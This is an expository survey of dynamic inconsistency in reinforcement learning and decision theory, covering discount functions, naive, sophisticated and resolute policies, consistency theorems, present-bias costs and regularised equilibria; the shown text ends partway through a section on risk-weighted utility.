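# Dynamic Inconsistency and Rational Sequential Choice in Reinforcement Learning Agents

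## Basic ideas of sequential choice and reinforcement learning

Dynamic inconsistency occurs when an agent judges a plan best, starts to carry it out, and then foreseeably comes to prefer abandoning it, although it has learned nothing unexpected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) discusses a standard example, a person who always plans to save for retirement but never does, because whenever a contribution is due she prefers to spend the money on one last indulgence. Economists have written about cases like hers since the 1950s. Philosophers ask what she ought to do, and control theorists find the same structure when they work out the best time to stop a gamble.

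Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can improve its behaviour by interacting with its surroundings. The agent acts, its environment responds with a new situation and a number (the reward), and the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Classical decision theory concerns a single choice at a single moment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls a static decision problem. A learning agent faces a sequential problem, in which today's choice affects what it can choose tomorrow, so it can make plans and depart from them. The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning rules out dynamic inconsistency because it assumes one particular way of weighing delayed rewards. Under other weightings, "the best policy" can mean more than one thing.

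### Markov decision processes and the Bellman equation

The standard model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's main textbook (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes an MDP in terms of states (the situations the agent can be in), actions, rewards, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state and reward after each action. One of its examples is a robot that collects empty cans. The robot's state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, go back and recharge. Searching finds the most cans, but searching on a low battery may drain it completely, in which case the robot has to be rescued and receives a reward of −3.

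"Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. A stationary policy depends only on the current state. Other policies may depend on the whole history of states and actions, and therefore on how much time has passed.

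The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of the rewards along a history with each reward weighted according to its delay:

G = d(0)·r₀ + d(1)·r₁ + d(2)·r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the one after it, and d is the discount function, with d(0) = 1. The textbook choice is exponential discounting, d(t) = γᵗ, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 the agent values only the immediate reward, and it becomes more farsighted as γ approaches 1. Discounting can also keep the total reward finite in a task that never ends. With γ below 1, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), whereas the undiscounted sum is infinite.

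The value of a state s under a policy, V(s), is the agent's expected return if it starts in s and follows the policy. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return if it takes action a in s and then follows the policy. Value and reward are easy to confuse. *Reinforcement learning*, Haas's guide for philosophers of mind, illustrates the difference with the example of making coffee. Drinking the coffee is rewarding and grinding the beans is not, but grinding has a high expected value because it leads to the coffee.

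Exponential discounting has a convenient property. The return from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step on. Averaging over what may happen turns this into the Bellman equation, where s′ stands for the next state:

V(s) = E[ r + γ·V(s′) ]

For the highest value that any policy can reach, V⋆, there is a version with a choice in it:

V⋆(s) = maxₐ E[ r + γ·V⋆(s′) ]

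Since V⋆(s′) already includes the value of acting optimally from s′ onward, a planner who knows it can solve a long problem one step at a time. In a finite MDP with γ below 1, this second equation has exactly one solution, and any policy that takes a maximising action in every state is optimal. Finding the exact solution is impractical in large problems such as backgammon, which has about 10²⁰ states, so learning algorithms mostly approximate it.

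The equation uses V⋆(s′), the value of the future as judged from s′, to make a choice at s. It therefore implicitly assumes that the agent ranks continuations from s′ the same way at s as it will on reaching s′. Exponential discounting guarantees this because the two valuations differ only by the factor γ. Bellman's principle of optimality expresses the same idea, that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021) treats a violation of this principle as the sign of dynamic inconsistency.

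### Changes of mind that are not inconsistent

An agent is dynamically inconsistent only if it reaches a situation that its policy provided for and now prefers an action other than the one the policy prescribes. A policy says what to do in every state that may come up, including states in which the agent has learned something new, so departing from an earlier intention is not always inconsistent. Suppose someone joins a gym but stays away after a doctor tells her that her knee will not stand the exercise. She is not inconsistent, because she has a reason that she lacked when she joined. Similarly, when the can-collecting robot sets out to search, finds its battery low and turns for home, it is carrying out its plan, because "recharge when low" was in its policy from the start.

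Dynamic inconsistency also differs from mistaken belief. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, list false beliefs and time inconsistency as separate ways in which an agent can fall short of optimal behaviour. If a person joins the gym because she underestimates how unpleasant exercise is, a correct estimate would have prevented the mistake. A dynamically inconsistent agent may have every estimate right, or it may be wrong only about what it will do later, like the naive chooser described below. Correcting that error changes the agent's behaviour, but its earlier and later preferences still conflict.

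### The gym example

A small MDP illustrates the conflict with numbers. It comes from *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025), which studies what an observer can infer about an agent's rewards from its behaviour. The agent starts outside a gym, where it can buy a membership for a reward of −1 or go home for a reward of 0. If it buys the membership, it can exercise for a reward of −16 or go home for 0. If it exercises, it receives a reward of 30 at the next step for the benefits of exercise, and the episode ends. The MDP is deterministic, and the agent knows all the rewards.

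The agent discounts hyperbolically. In general that means d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), and here k is 1, so the weights are 1 for an immediate reward, 1/2 for the next, 1/3 for the one after that. The same plans have these returns before and after the purchase:

| Plan | Return at the start | Return once the agent has bought |
|---|---|---|
| Go home without buying | 0 | no longer available |
| Buy, then go home | −1 | 0 |
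| Buy, exercise, enjoy | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | −16 + 30/2 = −1 |

At the start, the best plan is to buy the membership and then exercise. One step later, the membership is paid for and everything has gone as expected, but going home is now better than exercising.

The choice reverses because the relative weight of the cost (the effort of exercising) and the benefit (the later enjoyment) changes over time. Viewed from the start, the cost has weight 1/2 and the benefit 1/3, so the session is worth having only if the benefit exceeds 24, which is one and a half times the cost. At the gym door the weights are 1 and 1/2, so the benefit must exceed 32, twice the cost. A benefit of 30 is enough at the start but not at the door.

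What will such an agent do? That depends on how it plans, and the discount function alone does not settle it.

A naive chooser takes the first step of the plan that looks best now and wrongly assumes that it will carry out the rest. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) describes such an agent as one that "continuously deviates" from its earlier plans, because at each moment it solves the whole problem again and carries out only the current step of the solution. At the gym, it buys the membership intending to exercise, then solves the problem again and goes home. It has paid 1 and gained nothing, so it would have done better not to buy the membership.

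A sophisticated chooser reasons backwards, predicting its own later choices and picking the best action given them. It predicts that once it had the membership it would go home, since 0 is better than −1. Buying would therefore lead to going home with the membership, which is worth −1 judged before buying, so it goes home at once and gets 0. It makes no mistake and wastes nothing, but it misses the plan it ranks highest because it cannot rely on itself to finish it.

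An outside incentive could make that plan work. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on dynamic choice describes people who arrange penalties for their future selves, for instance by promising a friend that they will save. In the gym example, a penalty of more than 1 for going home after buying would make exercising the better choice at the door. The sophisticated chooser would then buy and exercise, and never incur the penalty.

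A resolute chooser picks the plan that is best by its initial standard and keeps to it. After getting the membership, it still weights the exercise by 1/2 and the enjoyment by 1/3. Exercising is therefore worth −8 + 10 = 2 and going home is worth 0, so it exercises. Its return by the initial standard is 1, compared with 0 for the sophisticated chooser and −1 for the naive one. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent can rationally act against its present preference in this way.

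Economists usually call this chooser precommitted. *General Stopping Behaviors of Naive and Non-Committed Sophisticated Agents* (2017), for example, uses the term for an agent that is aware of its inconsistency and able to commit, so it solves the problem once at the outset and sticks to the answer. The economists' term suggests an external device, like the ropes that held Odysseus to the mast, while the philosophers' term suggests strength of will, but the policy is the same in both cases.

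### The three policies defined

For the formal definitions, let h be a history, |h| the number of steps in it, and V(π, h, n) the expected sum of rewards from h onwards under policy π when the agent discounts as though it stood at time n:

V(π, h, n) = E[ d(n)·r₀ + d(n+1)·r₁ + d(n+2)·r₂ + … ]

The number n works like a clock reading. With n = |h| the clock has been running since the start, so the weights are those of the original plan. With n = 0 the agent has set the clock back and treats the present moment as the beginning. Skalse and Abate then define:

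- **Resolute:** there is no history h and no other policy π′ for which V(π′, h, |h|) is greater than V(π, h, |h|).
- **Naive:** after every history h, each action that π may take is one that some policy maximising V(·, h, 0) may also take there.
- **Sophisticated:** after every history h, each action a that π may take maximises Q(π, h, a, 0), the value of taking a now and following π itself from then on.

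Only the resolute policy keeps measuring time from the start. The naive and sophisticated policies both restart the measurement at every step. Under the naive policy, the agent chooses as if it will later follow whatever plan now looks best, while under the sophisticated policy it chooses as if it will later do what π actually prescribes.

(A warning for anyone who wants to compute with these definitions. Skalse and Abate also print a formula for a "resolute Q-function", and there the immediate reward lacks its weight d(t). Taken as printed, the formula puts exercising at −16 + 10 = −6 and sends the resolute agent home. With the weight restored, the figure is the correct 2.)

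Under exponential discounting, the differences vanish. Skalse and Abate prove that in an MDP with d(t) = γᵗ and 0 < γ < 1, the sets of optimal, resolute, naive and sophisticated policies are identical. Starting the clock at n instead of 0 multiplies every value by γⁿ, which changes no ranking, so the resolute policies are the optimal ones. A naive policy takes only actions that begin some optimal plan, and because the rankings are stable, those are the actions with the highest optimal Q-value. Each action of a sophisticated policy is best given the policy's own continuation, so no one-step change improves the policy. Its values therefore satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, whose only solution is the optimal values.

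We can check this with the gym example. With γ = 0.9, exercising is worth −16 + 27 = 11 at the door, and the whole plan is worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9 at the start, which equals −1 + 0.9 × 11. All three choosers buy and exercise. With hyperbolic weights, exercising is worth 2 from the start and −1 from the door. No positive factor turns −1 into 2, so the agent's later valuation is not a scaled copy of its earlier one, and the one-step shortcut fails.

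Policies of all three types exist, at least in episodic MDPs, where every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. Skalse and Abate need a restriction of this kind because the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, … add up to infinity, so returns in an endless task may be infinite too. Every episodic MDP has both a naive policy and a sophisticated policy that are stationary and deterministic.

A resolute policy may have to depend on time. In a second example from the same paper, an agent in a certain state chooses between a reward of 2 now and a reward of 3 one step later. If it starts in that state, the comparison is 2 against 3/2, and it takes the 2. If it gets there two steps into the episode, the comparison is 2/3 against 3/4, and a resolute agent waits for the 3. The right action in the same state depends on when the agent reaches it, so no stationary policy is resolute here. Learning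 algorithms that choose actions from the present state alone therefore cannot represent the resolute policy unless the state includes a clock.

More than one policy can be sophisticated, and a mixture of sophisticated policies need not be sophisticated. Suppose the enjoyment in the gym is worth 32 instead of 30, so that at the door, exercising and going home are both worth 0. A policy that would exercise there should buy at the start, for a return of about 1.67, while a policy that would go home there should not buy. Both policies are sophisticated, but an even mixture of them is not. With a half chance of exercising, buying is worth about 0.33, which is strictly better than not buying, yet the mixture buys only half the time. Skalse and Abate prove that cases of this kind exist. For an exponential discounter, by contrast, any mixture of optimal policies is also optimal.

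### Two uses of "time-consistent"

Writers apply the term "time-consistent" to both preferences and policies, and an agent can be time-consistent in one sense but not the other. Preferences are time-consistent if they do not reverse as time passes. Skalse and Abate call a discount function time-consistent if an agent that prefers one stream of rewards to another still prefers it when both streams are delayed by the same amount. Hyperbolic discounting does not meet this condition, and neither does any other non-exponential discount function, by a theorem covered in the next section.

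In much of control theory, a time-consistent policy is an equilibrium policy, also called a sophisticated policy. This approach treats the agent at different times as different players in a game and looks for a policy from which none of them wants to deviate. Other writers use the term for a policy that stays optimal by the initial objective. In the gym example, never buying is time-consistent in the equilibrium sense, buying and exercising is optimal by the initial objective, and the agent's preferences are time-inconsistent throughout. So a claim that an algorithm "finds a time-consistent policy" for a hyperbolic discounter usually means that it takes the agent's inconsistent preferences into account when planning. It does not mean that the algorithm has removed the inconsistency.

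### Where inconsistency comes from

Hyperbolic discounting is the best-known reason an agent might depart from its plan, but there are others. Discounting of any form reverses an agent's preference if the smaller, sooner of two rewards gains weight faster as both draw near and overtakes the larger, later one. Attitudes to risk can also cause a reversal when the value of an outcome depends on what else might have happened, because those other possibilities drop away as chance events resolve. Many people seem to value outcomes this way, since they would regret losing a gamble more if they had turned down a sure gain. An agent with incomplete preferences may depart from its plan without preferring to. In an example by the philosopher John Broome, Abraham can rank neither obeying God nor saving his son above the other, so he may set out to sacrifice Isaac and then turn back at the foot of the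 mountain, which is worse than never having set out. An agent whose goals will foreseeably change may make plans that its later goals give it reason to drop. An agent that forgets may not know how far through its plan it is, and the action that then looks best can differ from the one it planned. An agent may also have reason to abandon a plan if it is rewarded for a prediction of what it will do. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire pays a million dollars to anyone who tonight intends to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin tomorrow. By tomorrow the money has either arrived or not, so drinking the toxin gains nothing.

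## Theorems on discounting and the stability of plans

The agent in the gym example abandons its plan because the benefit of exercise loses weight relative to the effort as both draw near. In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz proved, in continuous time, that any agent whose weights depend only on delay can reverse its plans in this way unless it discounts exponentially. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) derives the result for agents that act in discrete steps and extends it to agents whose discount function changes with age.

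### Strotz's theorem

Let d(t) be the weight of a reward t steps away. Suppose the agent must choose between a reward of x on one date and a reward of 1 a step later. When the earlier date is t steps away, the agent prefers the earlier reward if x·d(t) > d(t + 1), that is, if x > d(t + 1)/d(t). If this ratio differs between two delays, then for any x between the two values, the agent's preference between the same two rewards depends on how far away they are.

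For the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, the ratio is 2/3 one step ahead and 1/2 at the moment of choice. If x is 7/12, halfway between them, then one step ahead the agent plans to wait for the reward of 1, because 7/12 is less than 2/3. When the moment comes, it takes the 7/12 instead, because 7/12 is more than 1/2.

An agent whose preferences survive every shift in time must therefore have the same ratio at all delays. Call the ratio γ. Then d(1) = γ, d(2) = γ², and in general d(t) = γᵗ, which is exponential discounting. The converse holds too, since moving closer to a set of rewards multiplies all their values by the same factor. (The case γ = 0 is an exception. Such an agent never reverses a strict preference, but today it is indifferent to everything that happens tomorrow, and tomorrow it will not be.)

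Strotz showed that a non-exponential discounter will change its plan in some decision problem, but there may be many others in which it keeps its plan. If the benefit of exercise in the gym example were 40 instead of 30, exercising would be worth −16 + 20 = 4 at the door, and the hyperbolic agent would carry out its plan.

### Weights that depend on the date

Lattimore and Hutter drop the assumption that only delay matters. Write w(k, t) for the weight that the agent, at time k, gives to a reward arriving at date t, with dates counted from 1. A separate list of weights for each k lets the agent become more or less farsighted with age. They call the whole table of weights time-consistent if, in every environment, the policies that are optimal by the weights of one time are also optimal by the weights of any other. Here the term applies to preferences. They prove that this holds exactly when,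 for every k, there is a positive number α(k) such that

w(k, t) = α(k)·w(1, t) for every date t from k onwards.

In words, the agent's weights on the remaining rewards must be proportional to the weights it started with. The condition is sufficient because scaling all the weights leaves every ranking of policies unchanged. It is necessary because, if the weights at time k were not proportional to the original ones, the relative weight of some two dates would have changed. A choice between rewards on those dates, with x set between the old and new ratios as before, would then produce a reversal.

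Strotz's theorem follows from the condition. If the weights depend only on delay, then w(2, t + 1) = w(1, t), because the delay is the same in both. The condition also gives w(2, t + 1) = α(2)·w(1, t + 1). So each initial weight is the previous one multiplied by the constant 1/α(2), which is exponential discounting.

But the condition has many other solutions. If an agent uses the same list of weights for dates throughout its life, then α(k) = 1 for every k and the agent is consistent, whatever the shape of the list. Up to scaling, every consistent agent is of this kind.

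| Discounting | Weight at time k of a reward at date t | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | γ^(t − k) | Yes |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) | No |
| Constant horizon | 1 for the next H steps, counting the present one, then 0 | No |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to a fixed date m, then 0 | Yes |
| Power | t^(−β), with β greater than 1 | Yes |

The consistency of power discounting does not contradict the claim that only exponential discounting is consistent, because that claim assumes that weights depend on delay alone. Under power discounting, they also depend on the date. With β = 2, an agent at date 1 gives tomorrow 1/4 of the weight of today. At date 10 it gives tomorrow 100/121, or about 83%. The agent has become far more patient, but it has not changed its mind, because at date 1 it already gave date 11 about 83% of the weight of date 10.

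The gym agent could use the same device by fixing its weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 to Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. At the door on Tuesday, it would still weight the exercise by 1/2 and Wednesday's benefit by 1/3, so it would exercise. It would behave like the resolute chooser, but without acting against its present preference, because that preference would not have changed since Monday. Like a resolute chooser, though, it may have to keep track of the date.

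Risk of death gives a natural reason for weights of this kind. Lattimore and Hutter mention a standard justification of exponential discounting, in which the agent dies with probability 1 − γ at every step and does not care about rewards after its death. Suppose instead that the risk varies with age, and let S(t) be the chance, judged at the start, of being alive at date t. An agent that has survived to date k should weight date t by S(t)/S(k). These weights are a scaled copy of S(t), so the agent is consistent even though they are not exponential.

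Exploration gives another reason. In a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly picks one of several gambles with unknown odds, a Bayesian agent with exponential discounting eventually stops experimenting because the benefits of learning more would come too late to matter to it. It may settle on an inferior gamble, and its total shortfall, compared with always picking the best gamble, then grows in proportion to time. More farsighted discounting, such as power discounting, can make the shortfall grow more slowly.

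### Whether consistency is a requirement of rationality

These theorems establish which preferences are consistent, but showing that a rational agent must have consistent preferences takes a further argument. Strotz's theorem shows that an agent cannot have all three of these features: weights that depend only on delay, weights that are not exponential, and preferences that never reverse. A hyperbolic discounter has the first two, so its preferences sometimes reverse. The theorem gives no reason why it should give up one of the first two instead.

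Lattimore and Hutter call inconsistency a "rational consequence" of maximising discounted utility, since at each moment the agent does what is best under its current discount weights. They do call it irrational for an agent to know that its preferences will change and to plan as if they would not. This criticism applies to naive planners but not to sophisticated hyperbolic discounters.

Consistency is also compatible with very odd preferences. An agent that never gives any weight to what happens on Tuesdays is consistent, and so is one that arbitrarily ignores everything after a fixed date. An argument that agents should be consistent needs a premise that the mathematics of discount functions doesn't supply, either about how an agent's earlier and later preferences bear on each other or about the harm that reversals do.

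### Small departures from consistency

The harm can be large. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent with a constant horizon of two steps. It values rewards at the present step and the next equally and ignores anything later. It can collect a single reward at any step, and the reward grows with waiting: 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, then 3/4, 4/5 and so on. At the first step it prefers 2/3 at the next step to 1/2 now, so it waits. At the second step it prefers 3/4 at the next step to 2/3 now, so it waits again. At every step it plans to collect at the next one, so it never collects anything. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 waits until the third step, takes 3/4, and never revises that plan.

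Do slight inconsistencies, such as rounding errors in a computer's discount weights, carry a similar danger? Lattimore and Hutter prove an upper limit on the damage. They compare the naive policy with the policy that is best by the initial weights, and measure the loss by those weights. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let Δ(k) be the sum, over all dates after k, of the absolute difference between the agent's weights at time k and at time k + 1. Then

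loss ≤ ε + Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T − 1),

where T is the first time at which everything still to come is worth at most ε by the initial weights.

A program that can look only N steps ahead is slightly inconsistent even if it discounts exponentially, because at every step it starts to consider a new date. With γ = 0.9 and N = 50, the bound on the loss is below 0.06, out of a possible total of about 10.

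The bound adds up the changes over the agent's whole effective lifetime, so a small change at every step is harmless only if few steps matter or the changes shrink toward zero. No better bound of this form is possible in general. Lattimore and Hutter construct cases in which, for any sufficiently small α, the sum is T − 2 + 2α and the loss is (T − 2)(1 − α), which is almost as large.

### Sophisticated policies and the missing Q-function

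An agent that foresees its changes of preference can plan around them by following a sophisticated policy, which Lattimore and Hutter call a subgame-perfect equilibrium of a game with one player for each time step. They prove that at least one such policy exists for any table of weights, consistent or not, provided that the sets of actions and observations are finite and rewards in the distant future become negligible. The second condition always holds if the weights have a finite sum. Hyperbolic weights have an infinite sum, so for them the theorem covers only environments that meet the condition. The proof cuts the problem off after n steps, finds an equilibrium by reasoning backwards from the end, and lets n grow. A subsequence of the resulting policies converges to a limit, which is an equilibrium of the infinite problem.

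The agent that never collected its reward has exactly two of these equilibria, one in which it collects at every odd step and one in which it collects at every even step. Each player does better to wait if the next player will collect, and to collect if the next player will wait. One equilibrium yields 1/2 at once and the other yields 2/3 a step later. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first player, who can choose between them, should choose the one that yields 2/3, but they leave open the general question of which equilibrium is rational. They count this ambiguity as a reason to design agents with consistent weights.

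There may also be no discount function under which a sophisticated policy is the best policy. The proof uses an agent that arrives by chance in one of two situations. In both, it chooses between taking 4 at once and continuing. If it continues, it receives 1 immediately and can then either wait, receiving 1 and then 3, or stop for a single reward, which is 3 in one situation and 1 in the other. The agent weights successive rewards by 2, 1 and 2 at the first choice, and by 3 and 1 at the second.

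Taking 4 at once is worth 8 by the first set of weights. Continuing and then waiting gives rewards of 1, 1 and 3, worth 2 + 1 + 6 = 9. If the single reward is 1, the agent predicts that it will wait, because waiting will be worth 3 + 3 = 6 and stopping only 3, so it continues. If the single reward is 3, the agent predicts that it will stop, because stopping will be worth 9. Continuing would then be worth only 2 + 3 = 5, so it takes the 4. The agent therefore chooses the sequence 1, 1, 3 over 4 in the first case and 4 over the sequence in the second, although the cases differ only in a reward that it collects in neither, and no fixed weights on dates produce both choices.

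Skalse and Abate also reason backwards to construct their stationary, deterministic sophisticated policies for episodic problems. No state can recur in such a problem, so they can sort the states by the longest path that remains, choose the agent's action in the last states, and then work back through the earlier ones.

Without a fixed limit on the number of steps, a stationary sophisticated policy still exists, but it may have to be random. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, a hyperbolic agent can take a reward of 1 and then, with probability 0.99, face the same choice again two steps after the last one. Or it can walk down a long corridor to a reward of 100, worth 100/30 or about 3.33 when it sets out. If it would never enter the corridor, taking the small rewards for as long as they last is worth about 3.01, so it should enter now. If it would always enter at the next opportunity,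 taking one small reward first is worth about 4.1, so it should put the corridor off. Neither fixed rule is sophisticated. (Skalse and Abate state this for every deterministic policy, but their argument covers only stationary ones. A policy that counts its visits and enters the corridor on every 34th is deterministic and does pass the test, since putting the corridor off is worth slightly more than 3.33 at every visit except those.)

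These facts matter for learning because standard methods search for one optimal Q-function, a table with a value for each action in each state. Under exponential discounting, a policy is optimal if and only if it always takes an action with the highest value in the current state. Naive policies have such a table, and so do resolute policies if the table has separate entries for each time, but sophisticated policies do not.

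The tie in the gym example with a benefit of 32 shows why. If p is the probability that the agent would exercise once it reached the door, it should buy a membership when p is above 3/8 and go straight home when p is below 3/8. A single table would have to mark buying as either right or wrong, but whether it is right depends on how the agent breaks the tie one step later. More generally, if a table decided which actions were allowed in each state, any mixture of allowed policies would also be allowed, but a mixture of sophisticated policies may not be sophisticated.

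Skalse and Abate make the table unique again by choosing, by convention, the policy that splits every tie evenly. They prove that each episodic problem has exactly one such policy and call its Q-function the sophisticated Q-function. In the example, p is then 1/2 and the agent buys. However, a policy that never buys and would go home from the door is also sophisticated, and its first action is a mistake according to this table.

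The Bellman equation, which makes exponential Q-functions easy to learn, also fails for other discount functions. The value of the present state then depends on the values of the next states with discounting started at step 1, which depend on the values of the states after them with discounting started at step 2, and so on. An exact calculation needs a separate set of values for each starting step.

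### What present-biased planners lose

Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, work out how much worse naive and sophisticated agents do than an agent with stable preferences, under a simple kind of non-exponential discounting. The agent multiplies any cost or reward in the present step by a factor b greater than 1 and counts all later steps equally. It has to get from a starting point to a goal through a network of one-way steps, each with a cost.

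They prove that a sophisticated agent's route never costs more than b times the cheapest route. The proof works backwards from the goal, assuming at each point that the bound holds from every point the agent could move to next. The true cost of the agent's route is at most its perceived cost, because b only inflates costs. Its perceived cost is at most that of stepping onto the cheapest route, since otherwise the agent would have taken that step. By this assumption, the perceived cost of stepping onto the cheapest route is at most b times the cost of the first step plus b times the cost of the rest, which is b times the cheapest total.

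No comparable bound holds for naive agents. Kleinberg and Oren had shown in 2014 that a naive agent's cost can exceed the minimum by a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Suppose b is 2 and an agent must do a task on one of eleven days. The task costs 1 on the first day and 1.9 times as much on each following day. Each day before the last, doing the task feels to the naive agent like twice today's cost, while waiting until tomorrow feels like 1.9 times today's cost, so it waits. It does the task on the last day at a cost of 1.9¹⁰, or about 613. The sophisticated agent foresees on the first day that if it waits, it will wait again on the second day and do the task on the third at a cost of 3.61. Doing the task now feels like a cost of 2, so it does the task on the first day at an actual cost of 1.

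When the agent collects rewards instead of incurring costs, the ranking reverses and the naive agent does better than the sophisticated one. Suppose the same numbers are the sizes of a reward that the agent can take once, on any of the eleven days. The naive agent waits for the largest reward but gives in on the tenth day and takes about 323. The sophisticated agent predicts that it would give in on the tenth day, so it has a reason to give in on the ninth, and so on back to the first day, when it takes 1.

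| | Task with rising cost | Reward that grows |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | pays 1 | gets 613 |
| Naive agent | pays 613 | gets 323 |
| Sophisticated agent | pays 1 | gets 1 |
| Naive agent, any network | loss can be exponential | gets at least 1/b of the best |
| Sophisticated agent, any network | pays at most b times the best | loss can be exponential |

Foresight can hurt an agent even when only costs are involved. Kleinberg and colleagues construct a network in which, if b is 2, one route costs 100 now and 1 later, but the agent will procrastinate over the last part and raise its cost to almost 2. Another route costs nothing now and almost 202 later. The naive agent doesn't foresee its procrastination and takes the first route, for a total cost of about 102. The sophisticated agent does foresee it, and the added cost is just enough to make it choose the second route, which costs nearly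 twice as much in total.

Kleinberg and colleagues also consider agents that misjudge their own b. If an agent overestimates b, its cost is at most its estimate times the lowest possible cost. If it underestimates b even slightly, its worst-case cost is exponential, as it is for a fully naive agent. In the eleven-day task, an agent whose true b is 2 incurs a cost of 613 if it believes b is 1.8, and a cost of 1 if it believes b is 2.2.

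Removing options can help a sophisticated agent. If the growing reward were unavailable on the tenth day, the agent would know that from the ninth day it could only wait for the full amount. It would then prefer to wait on every earlier day and collect 613 instead of 1. Kleinberg and colleagues show that, for any network, removing a small fraction of the steps can replace the exponential loss with one that grows only as a power of the network's size.

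Raising the reward is less reliable. In one example, a sophisticated agent with b = 2 completes a task for a reward of 9 or 11 but refuses to start for 10. At 10, a lazy detour that the agent would have abandoned at 9 becomes worth finishing. The agent foresees that it would take the detour, so the whole task seems to require 11 units of effort.

In all these comparisons, "best" refers to the sum of costs or rewards without the factor b. Leaving out b treats present bias as a distortion. Lattimore and Hutter instead measure losses by the agent's initial weights, which favours its earliest preferences over its later ones. Someone who thinks an agent's present preferences should govern what it does now could reject both measures, and the size of the losses alone would not show that person to be wrong.

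### Finding equilibria with a bonus for randomness

An equilibrium may exist and still be hard to compute. For exponential discounters, a standard method is policy iteration, which calculates the values of the current policy, switches to the actions that look best by those values, and repeats. Each round produces a policy at least as good as the last, so the process converges to the optimum.

With inconsistent preferences, the climb can turn into a cycle. This happens to the earlier agent with a two-step horizon and a growing reward. If it starts from the policy of never collecting, collecting now is best at every step, so its next policy is to always collect. Under that policy, waiting is best at every step, which brings back the policy of never collecting.

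Two mathematical papers from 2026 use entropy regularisation to make the problem more tractable. The agent receives a bonus for acting randomly, equal to a number λ times the entropy of its choice, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over its actions. The agent then has a unique best response to any continuation, which is to take each action with probability proportional to exp(value/λ). Tied actions are therefore equally likely, and small changes in value cause only small changes in behaviour.

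Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, consider infinite-horizon problems with infinitely many states and possibly unbounded rewards. The value of a reward may depend on the time and state from which the agent judges it, so the theorems cover other sources of inconsistency besides discounting. They prove that an equilibrium exists for every positive weight λ on the entropy bonus. As λ shrinks to zero, some sequence of these equilibria approaches an equilibrium of the original problem, which has no bonus. This equilibrium may involve random actions, which cannot be ruled out in general because earlier work found finite problems with no deterministic equilibrium.

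The assumptions exclude some familiar cases. The discount weights must have a finite sum, which rules out plain hyperbolic discounting but allows a version that raises the hyperbolic weights to a power slightly above 1. The agent must choose from a continuous range of actions, and rewards and transitions must vary smoothly with the action. The environment must tend to bring the agent back from extreme states.

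Cao and Wang prove that if the discounting is strong enough and satisfies a further restriction on its form, policy iteration converges exponentially fast and the regularised equilibrium is unique within the class of value functions they consider. Under weak discounting, policy iteration may not converge. In their two-state example, it settles into a cycle between two policies, even though the regularised equilibrium can be unique.

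They also bound how far the policy reached after n rounds is from an equilibrium of the original problem. One part of the error comes from the bonus and is proportional to λ(1 + |ln λ|), so a smaller λ reduces it. The other part comes from stopping after n rounds. Their bound on this part is multiplied each round by a constant factor proportional to 1/λ. The bound shrinks when the factor is below 1, but if λ is too small for the strength of the discounting, the factor exceeds 1 and the guarantee no longer holds.

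Huang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency*, prove a stronger convergence result in a different setting. Time is continuous and ends at a fixed date, and the agent's actions affect the average direction in which the state moves but not the size of its random fluctuations. From any sufficiently smooth starting point, policy iteration converges exponentially fast to an equilibrium of the problem with the bonus. The usual proof does not apply because values need not rise from round to round. Huang and colleagues instead show that the process converges because successive rounds differ by less and less, and then prove that its limit is an equilibrium. They leave the case in which actions also affect the fluctuations to future research.

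In both papers the algorithm computes the value of each policy from a known model of the environment, so the convergence theorems do not extend to an agent that must estimate those values from experience. Cao and Wang bound the amount the agent could gain by changing its action at a single step. This error can be zero for a policy that does very badly by other standards. In the eleven-day reward problem, for example, the only sophisticated policy has zero error, although it takes 1 on the first day when 613 was available.

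## Arguments and theorems on attitudes to risk over time

An agent can abandon a plan even if it is indifferent to delay and its attitude to risk never changes, because chance events rule out possibilities that it considered when it planned. The debate about such agents centers on the independence axiom, which requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged.

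### An Allais choice in two stages

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people's preferences conflict with expected utility theory, which ranks gambles by the average utility of their outcomes, weighted by probability. A two-stage version shows how this conflict affects an agent that acts over time. With probability 0.89, the agent receives utility 1 and the process ends. With probability 0.11, it chooses between utility 1 for sure and a gamble that gives utility 2 with probability 10/11 and 0 otherwise.

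Suppose the agent ranks gambles by risk-weighted expected utility, a rule that the philosopher Lara Buchak developed in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). The agent begins with the worst possible outcome and adds each improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. When the possible utilities are 0, 1 and 2, this gives

value = r(chance of at least 1) + r(chance of 2).

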